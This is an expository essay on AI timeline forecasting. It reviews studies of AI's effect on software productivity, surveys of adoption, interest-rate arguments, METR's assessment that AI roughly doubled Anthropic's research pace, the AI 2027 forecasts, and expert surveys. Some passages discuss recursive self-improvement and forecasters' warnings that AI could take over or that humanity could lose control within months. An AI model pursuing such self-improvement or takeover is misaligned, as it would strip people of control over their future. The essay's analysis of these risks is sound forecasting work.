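Field studies follow many more people for longer, but without random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. Productivity was measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer, where a pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to add to the shared code.

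He and colleagues studied records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate was a 46% increase. Output rose about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14 to 18%, not clearly distinguishable from zero, though these methods probably attribute some of AI's effect to general changes at the company.

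The company paid for as much AI as its developers wanted, so He and colleagues regard their result as an upper limit for a typical firm. Their data are also consistent with METR's first trial. Output rose by 44% in code projects the company had started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate is uncertain.

The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, would not show up in the rate of undone changes.

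In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work through to finished software. Using data on over 100,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub, they matched developers who adopted AI with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

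| Output per developer | Increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking numbers with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. If G is the factor by which output grew at one stage, the standard formula with their best-fitting values gives the growth at the next as

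(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Tools that only complete lines of code multiplied the number of lines written by 3.28. Applying the formula once for each of the five stages between lines and releases gives a 9% increase in releases, and the measured increase was 10%. In this model, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by less than 10% if people did everything else at their old speed. Agents have raised releases further because they also do some of the later work. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between the increases in code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of that work.

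New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents became popular to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the app stores with usage data. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that received fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no time to find them. The study also excludes most of the software that companies write for themselves, where AI may be more valuable.

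The amount of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much it increases programmers' output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. In the data they released in 2026, the resulting increase in code contributions was 3.6%.

### How many firms use AI, and what they gain

Surveys of AI adoption produce widely different estimates. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used American census data from late 2025 to estimate that firms using AI accounted for 11% of employment, and that this share had recently fallen. The census question asked about AI use "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, when the Census Bureau changed it to ask about "any business function". According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper,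 18% of firms reported using AI under the new question, and these firms accounted for 32% of employment. AI use cannot have tripled in a few weeks, so most of the difference must come from the wording.

Growth since then has been gradual. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates between 17% and 20% up to May, and Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, gives 22% by the end of July. Surveys of workers find higher rates, partly because people use AI even when their employer hasn't adopted it. TechInformed cites one in which 41% of respondents used generative AI for work in November 2025.

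Most of this use is shallow. The share of workers who use AI is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations, but the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that it reaches half in fewer than 3% of job tasks. In the Census working paper, 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it.

Companies' use of AI has changed more than its effect on their profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the figure stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

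The large executive survey covered about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. @IT's *Doesn't AI Raise Productivity?* (2026), a Japanese report on the survey, says that 69% of the firms used AI but 89% saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year, far below the 30% annual growth in Matthew Barnett's definition of transformative AI. But the survey ended in January 2026, before some of the most capable agents came out, and executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week may not know what it could do for their staff.

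### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think history gives reason to expect slow adoption. In their view, inventing a method, building useful products with it and reorganising work around those products are separate steps, and people and institutions limit the speed of the last. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades", as electricity's did in factories.

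Companies' reasons for not using AI give this some support. In an August 2026 New York Fed survey of businesses in its region, over a third of those not using AI worried about privacy or security, and about as many doubted its accuracy. Roughly a third lacked staff who could use it well. Cost was the least common reason, so cheaper models alone would not lead most of these businesses to adopt AI.

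*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with past technologies. Early adoption may not be slow by historical standards either. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* compares its pace with that of personal computers in the 1980s. A more basic problem is that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about AI's effects, so someone could accept everything they say about adoption and still expect a company to build AGI by 2030. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan's comments as allowing for steady progress to something very much like AGI over the next few decades.

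### Erdil's multi-decade case

Ege Erdil forecasts both AI's abilities and its economic effects. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. He placed himself between Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years, and the economist William Nordhaus, who thought it might take more than a century. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median for American economic growth above 5% is later, around 2055 to 2060.

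He sees no trend that would automate everything within two or three years if it continued. He also expects agents to struggle with things people find easy, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. For example, a computer can beat anyone at chess, but robots find it hard to clear a cluttered table. He thinks companies will discover many such gaps as they put agents to work. Finally, he doubts that AI could improve itself very rapidly through better software without a matching growth in computing power.

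Revenue growth is the best trend to set against his first point. Sherwood News put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who said it was near $70 billion. Reuters, also citing a source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. If these reports are right, the two companies have a combined annualised revenue of about $135 billion, whereas Mint's article had put all AI revenue at about $50 billion.

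If that figure tripled every year, it would take between five and six years to match the earnings of all the world's workers, very roughly $60 trillion. This is far too crude to use as a forecast, because companies rarely keep tripling once they are large, and some customers may be paying for experiments they will abandon. But it shows that an economic trend can point to the early 2030s, and customers' spending is harder to dismiss than a test score.

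Erdil's doubt about self-improvement matters more, because AI research could be automated before the rest of the economy changes. An AI company can use a new model on its own code the day it is ready, without having to persuade hospitals or payroll departments to trust it. This was Ajeya Cotra's main reason for shortening her timelines in 2022, and Dwarkesh Patel now argues much the same. If they are right, adoption figures could look ordinary until shortly before AGI.

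The bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues found could also hold back AI research. If AI writes experiments much faster but a company doesn't have the chips to run more of them, research will speed up far less than coding. Speed-ups inside AI companies, such as the factor of 1.7 behind the forecasts of November 2026, are therefore better evidence on this point than national surveys.

### What interest rates suggest

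Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for investors' beliefs about AGI in interest rates. They published their argument in January 2023, in *AGI and the EMH*, whose title refers to the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. Both beliefs should raise long-term interest rates. In the simplest model,

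r = ρ + γg,

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how much people prefer to have money sooner, g is expected growth, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Long-term rates after inflation were below 2% at the time. Chow and his colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was not close or markets were badly wrong.

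The argument is strong against near-certainty that AGI is coming soon, but much weaker against a moderate chance. Suppose investors think growth will either stay at 2% for 30 years, or rise to 30% after ten. The model then gives these rates on a 30-year bond:

| Chance of the boom | Yearly rate after inflation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

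The rate rises slowly at first because a bond's payment would be worth very little to people who had become hundreds of times richer. Nearly all of the bond's value comes from the possibility of ordinary growth, so a 20% chance of a boom lowers its price by only about a fifth. Spread over 30 years, that raises the annual rate by 0.7 percentage points. Government borrowing or an ageing population could move rates by as much, so nobody could confidently infer a 20% chance of AGI from them.

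Investors may also be wrong. Anyone who expects interest rates to soar can profit by borrowing long-term at today's rates, and Chow and his colleagues think the scarcity of such bets is informative. But the few people who hold this view may have too little money to move the market, and those who expect extinction don't expect to live to spend the profits.

### What weak effects say about dates

If today's AI could do most office jobs cheaply and reliably, companies would have strong reasons to use it for more than a few tasks, and more than 37% of McKinsey's respondents would probably see some effect on profits. Weak economic effects are therefore good evidence that AI cannot yet replace most workers, especially in software, where companies already use AI heavily. They are poorer evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2030. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites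 a 2013 forecast that assumed automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency, an assumption that generative AI made obsolete within about a decade.

A small effect today is also compatible with both fast and slow forecasts. If AI does 1% of work now and its share triples each year, it will reach 100% in about four years. If the share grows by 20% a year, that will take about 25 years. Forecasters should therefore revise their views based on the share's growth rate rather than its current size.

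So far, AI revenue has roughly tripled each year, while the share of firms using AI rose only from 18% to 22% in about eight months. That share wouldn't capture a rapid change in how much each firm uses AI, because a company that drafts one advertisement with it counts the same as one that runs its accounts with it. Finished work per person would be a better guide. If agents start to do the reviewing, testing and planning as well as the coding, the rise in software releases should climb from 30% towards the 180% rise in commits. If it stays near 30% while AI test scores keep improving, forecasters with short timelines should lengthen them.

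## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Extending a trend assumes that its cause will continue at about the same strength. For most of AI's history, that cause was human researchers using more and more chips. If AI systems now do part of the research, progress should speed up, the better systems should speed it up again, and forecasts based on past rates will predict advances too late. In the extreme case, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement.

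AI can speed up research without causing an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose that each generation of models lets a company do 30% more research per month, but that the next equal gain takes 60% more research. If one generation takes 12 months, the next takes nearly 15 and the one after that 18. The feedback is real but too weak to sustain itself. If growth in chips and staff adds another 60% to the research done per month, the same three generations take 12, 9 and 7 months. Progress then accelerates, but only while spending keeps growing. AI may pay for some of that spending, since more revenue means more money for computing power, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

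In July 2026, METR published a guide by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham to a new paper that models whether this feedback could sustain itself. An earlier paper by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu shows why public data can't easily settle the question. They used records from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. It could in one version of their model, which would let automated researchers keep accelerating progress, but not in another version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

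### From faster coding to faster progress

Claims about AI's effect on research often conflate how fast people write code, how fast they complete research, and how fast the resulting models improve. A large speedup in coding can lead to only a small speedup in model improvement.

Suppose that a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and that AI makes this ten times as fast. A week's work now takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of a week, so the researcher works 1.56 times as fast. If half the length of a typical project goes on waiting for experiments to run, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

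1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.56) = 1.22.

Models also improve because training runs get larger. By Epoch AI's growth figures, better algorithms account for about 46% of the growth in effective compute, and larger training runs for the rest. If training runs keep growing at the same rate, models improve only about 10% faster than before.

| | If coding is ten times as fast | If coding takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
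| A researcher's own work | 1.56 times as fast | 1.67 times |
| A whole project | 1.22 times | 1.25 times |
| Improvement of the models | 1.10 times | 1.12 times |

The shares of time are invented, but Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary software. To speed up progress much more, AI has to help with the other parts of the work, especially choosing which experiments to run, so that the company learns more from each hour on its chips. AI researchers call this skill research taste, and Mowshowitz describes a lot of talk that it is the main thing companies still need people for.

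### The AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project popularized the feedback argument in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company, supported by several forecasts. The group first extended METR's time-horizon trend to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of the best human programmers at an AI company faster and more cheaply. It then estimated how long people would take to get from there to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) without AI help, and shortened that time to account for the AI programmers' contribution.

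The forecast assumed that AI would speed up algorithmic progress much less than coding. In the story, by March 2027 the company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best programmer, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. The SAR arrives about half a year later.

The group also thought time horizons would probably double faster and faster. This looked right in the first weeks after *AI 2027* was published. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* reported that the horizons of OpenAI's newest models fit the group's faster curve rather than METR's original trend of doubling every seven months.

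In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, published a long criticism of the timelines model. His main target was the accelerating curve, on which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then all the later ones together, however many there are, fit into

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting length. On this curve, an AI that can now do 15-minute tasks would reach month-long tasks in 28 months. An AI that can now do tasks of about a second would take 39 months, although its starting horizon is about a thousand times shorter. With a constant doubling time, the two would take 42 and 87 months. titotal argued that the results of a model this insensitive to the current state of AI mostly reflected its assumptions, and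 that the curve fitted the past data poorly.

Eli Lifland, who had led the timelines work, acknowledged and corrected several of the errors titotal found, but he still defended the accelerating curve. He argued that people can work on projects of almost any length, so for AI to match them at everything, its horizon must eventually stop being a limit, which can't happen with a constant doubling time. He also thought that each doubling might require fewer new skills as tasks get longer, so going from one year to two would be easier than going from one hour to two.

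Lifland's argument is a good reason to expect some acceleration eventually. But it doesn't show that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, rather than 2%, or that the acceleration had already started, and the date depends heavily on both. With 2%, the horizon would take almost 19 years to become infinite.

### How the group's dates moved

The forecasters' median dates were already later than the story's when they published it, and Kokotajlo said later in 2025 that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the story. The group's later revisions refer to several milestones, such as the Automated Coder, which comes before the SAR, so a later date in one row of this table does not always mean a more cautious forecast.

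| Date of the forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the story, a superhuman coder in March 2027 and an SAR about half a year later |
| December 2025 | A new model, with representative dates about four years later than before |
| First quarter of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Little change; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029 |
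| November 2026 | All the forecasters think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 |

In the November forecast, Lifland's median date for the SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. The forecasters also gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. These figures assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Within a year, the group had moved its dates by several years in one direction and then most of the way back. Forecasters should revise their dates when they get new evidence, but a model that includes feedback is also very sensitive to its inputs. A slightly higher estimate of today's speed-up makes the next predicted speed-up come sooner, which moves later ones forward too.

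### What the companies reported

Before November, most of the evidence on how much AI was speeding up research came from AI companies' reports about themselves. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic dated the stage at which AI can build and train its own successors "20XX?". But it also reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the company's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

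Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work to estimate what an eightfold increase in code meant for research output. Under all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Other people at METR disagreed with his assumptions. He also noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but a second human had not.

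His result depends on the doubtful assumption that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. In the GitHub study, developers who adopted all kinds of AI tools produced 17 times as many lines but released only 1.3 times as many versions of their software. Anthropic's researchers are a different group, but people will merge code that is barely worth having when it takes almost no effort to write.

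Anthropic also suggested that Claude Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this, on the most natural reading, to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical employees could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Its author thought a gain that large was very unlikely, but would have radically shortened their timelines if convinced of it.

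METR distrusted such self-reports too. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February assessment of risks from automated research, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

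In September, Anthropic reported a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led" under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated that Claude would lead most of the work by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, and an agent can lead work without finishing it any sooner than a person would have.

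OpenAI published success rates for its agents, which in October still failed about two-thirds of research tasks of four to eight hours. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster. *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist, collects these remarks but gives no measurements to go with them.

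Naam drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the companies' data. He estimates that agents at OpenAI can reliably do only 16 minutes of a researcher's real work. If so, they look unlikely to take over research next year.

Naam's data are good evidence against forecasts that apply benchmark horizons directly to real work. They are weaker evidence against the claim that AI already speeds up research, because an unreliable assistant can still save a researcher a lot of time. Naam also used hardly any data from Anthropic, which had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

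### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR saw some of those missing data. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark results for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

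METR's main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models mattered a lot to this estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, that finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had given a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models.

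METR based its overall judgement only partly on the index. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

An acceleration can have causes other than AI research assistants. Epoch AI had linked an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, and found that two straight lines fit the data better than a single curve. A new technique can steepen the trend once, whereas a self-reinforcing loop should keep steepening it.

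METR therefore looked for other explanations. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, "perhaps" about 80%. Employees told METR that most of the benefit came from AI helping people, although there were signs that AI working on its own would soon contribute more.

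In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

The factor of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used in November comes from the 80% figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's own figure for the total acceleration was also 1.7, but this is a coincidence.

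A 1.9-fold speedup is very large by the rough arithmetic for coding and research. If larger training runs supply 54% of progress and have not sped up, everything else must be improving nearly three times as fast as before to produce it. Faster coding alone is very unlikely to achieve that. Either AI already helps with much more than code, or the index overstates how much the models have improved.

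### How firm the estimate is

METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under reasonable alternative methods. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend would presumably be the better guide to real progress. The choice makes a large difference to how much AI is contributing:

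| Total speed-up | AI's contribution, if AI causes 80% of the increase |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 1.08 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative) | 2.52 |

Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress since then look fast. The index also includes only tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. If Anthropic's models have improved much less at messier work, the company could double its rate of progress on the index without getting much closer to an automated researcher. Naam raised the same objection. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepted it might be overstating the acceleration for this reason.

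METR's estimate could also understate the current pace, because it is an average over the year since October 2025 and would be too low if the pace rose during that year. METR found no serious shortage of algorithmic ideas, data or chips that would stop progress during the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information.

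### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material, which they did. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

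Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would help competitors go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

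Anthropic had conflicting incentives in what it told the public about how much AI was speeding up research. It was preparing to sell shares, and rapid progress might attract investors. But its safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI accelerates research, so it could have to do more about the risks if the figure were high.

In the one case that outsiders can partly check, the company seems to have understated the speed-up from AI. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as significant but below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told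 readers more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but based her view on reading her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had since crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

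### Forecasters' reactions

The AI Futures Project named METR's report as the biggest of many reasons for its November revision. The forecasters wrote that, if METR was right, AI was accelerating research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Lifland worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, and the group called for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development.

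Paul Christiano, who had disagreed with Yudkowsky years earlier about the importance of AlphaGo, gave three days of lectures that month. He told Dwarkesh Patel, whose timelines had also shortened sharply, that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months on the current path. He called for a pause until the alignment and security of AI systems were much better.

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these revisions but thought some people were going too far. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not very far below. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had come close to one by the end of 2028.

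He was also puzzled that the report had surprised so many people, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. By the rule about expected evidence, somebody who already believed the companies should have shortened their timelines before November and changed them little when METR confirmed the claims.

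### Did the study justify the revisions?

METR's report was news to people who had not believed the companies. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is hard to attribute to their expectations. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, well below 1.7. But the estimate from all developers' models implies about 1.3, which is at the top of his range. How surprised he should be depends a great deal on which set of models gives the better baseline.

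Even a 1.9-fold speed-up would not bring Lifland's date forward to 2027. Suppose that in November 2026 an SAR was about 3.6 years away at the old rate of progress, which would put it in mid-2030. At 1.9 times that rate, it would take 1.9 years and arrive in autumn 2028. The true effect should be smaller, because the earlier forecast already allowed for some future acceleration.

For the SAR to arrive in 2027, the pace has to keep rising. If the pace starts at 1.9 and doubles every year, the SAR arrives in about January 2028. If it doubles every six months, the date is October 2027. The date therefore depends heavily on whether anything will stop the acceleration. METR trusted the conclusion on that question least, and Anthropic hid most of the analysis behind it.

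Evidence that readers can't see can still be informative, but its value depends on the judgement of the team that saw it. Readers of METR's report can only guess how often a team given this mixture of evidence would reach the same conclusion about a company where AI was contributing much less.

Suppose a forecaster gave a 30% chance that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by half or more, and thought METR was four times as likely to report what it did if that was true as if it was false. The report should raise the 30% to 63%. If the forecaster gives an SAR by the end of 2027 a 40% chance with such a speed-up and a 5% chance without it, the overall probability of an SAR by then rises from about 16% to 27%. Even if the forecaster were certain of the speed-up, that probability would be only 40%, because the remaining doubt is about what happens next.

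On these numbers, METR's report justified clearly shorter timelines, but a forecaster would need other reasons to expect the acceleration to continue before concluding that an SAR in 2027 is more likely than not. The AI Futures Project says it has such reasons. Its model also assumed strong feedback before the report came out, so a faster start moved its dates much more than it would move Naam's. Mowshowitz's figure of somewhat under 50% is easier to defend on the public evidence, though it too goes well beyond what METR measured.

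In late November, according to Zvi, OpenAI published a record of how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had improved over time, and invited other companies to do the same. Perplexity is another way of expressing prediction error. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.73, or about 5.6, as if the model were choosing among 5.6 equally likely tokens. Such a record wouldn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics. But if several companies published comparable figures, along with the compute they had used, outsiders could check whether the same amount of compute was producing improvements faster than before.

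## Surveys and studies of why forecasters disagree

Forecasters who read the same METR report in November 2026 predicted different dates. To find out why people disagree, researchers have surveyed thousands of people or asked a few who disagree to compare their reasoning in detail. Their results suggest four sources of disagreement: forecasters answer different questions, different kinds of people choose to answer, forecasters start with different assumptions, and they weigh the same evidence differently.

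### What different groups expect

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It ran the latest in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The latest dates in this table come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Each date is the year by which the researchers' combined forecast reaches a 50% probability, except the 2016 figure on occupations, which is the median individual answer.

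| Survey | Researchers | Machines can do every task | Every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 100 years away |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier between two surveys 14 months apart, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 results, also gives a combined forecast of a 10% chance that machines will reach this level by 2027.

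In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, about 1,800 people had answered one question about general AI by late July, and about 1,900 had answered another.

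| Group | Date of the forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
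| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

All these forecasts predate November 2026, so the forecasters had not seen METR's report on Anthropic or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed also answered before the programming agents of 2025 and 2026 came out.

The institute's medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. An expert who gave that 80% chance and a conditional median of 2050 would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

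Metaculus users were forecasting easier milestones. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a form of Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn to play an old Atari game. The stronger milestone requires passing a longer Turing test, scoring highly on academic and programming questions, and being able to assemble a model car. A system could do all this and still be worse than a good lawyer at legal work. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 forecasts on the site had shortened from about 50 years to about five, even for milestones that require a robot.

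Definitions don't explain all the differences in the table. The AI Impacts milestone includes physical work, so it should be harder to reach than the institute's, yet its median date is earlier. Some of this could come from how each organisation combined its forecasts, or from the institute's requirement that most of the panel agree. The two groups of respondents may also have had different views.

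### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore how long adoption might take.

In the 2024 survey, the researchers put the date when machines can do every occupation 56 years after the date when they can do every task. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation.

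In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asks whether the researchers really expect people to build AI that outperforms humans at everything and then leave it largely unused for generations. Other answers make this hard to believe. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave an 80% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within 30 years of machines outperforming people at every task. It would be odd for such rapid progress to take many more decades to automate the last jobs.

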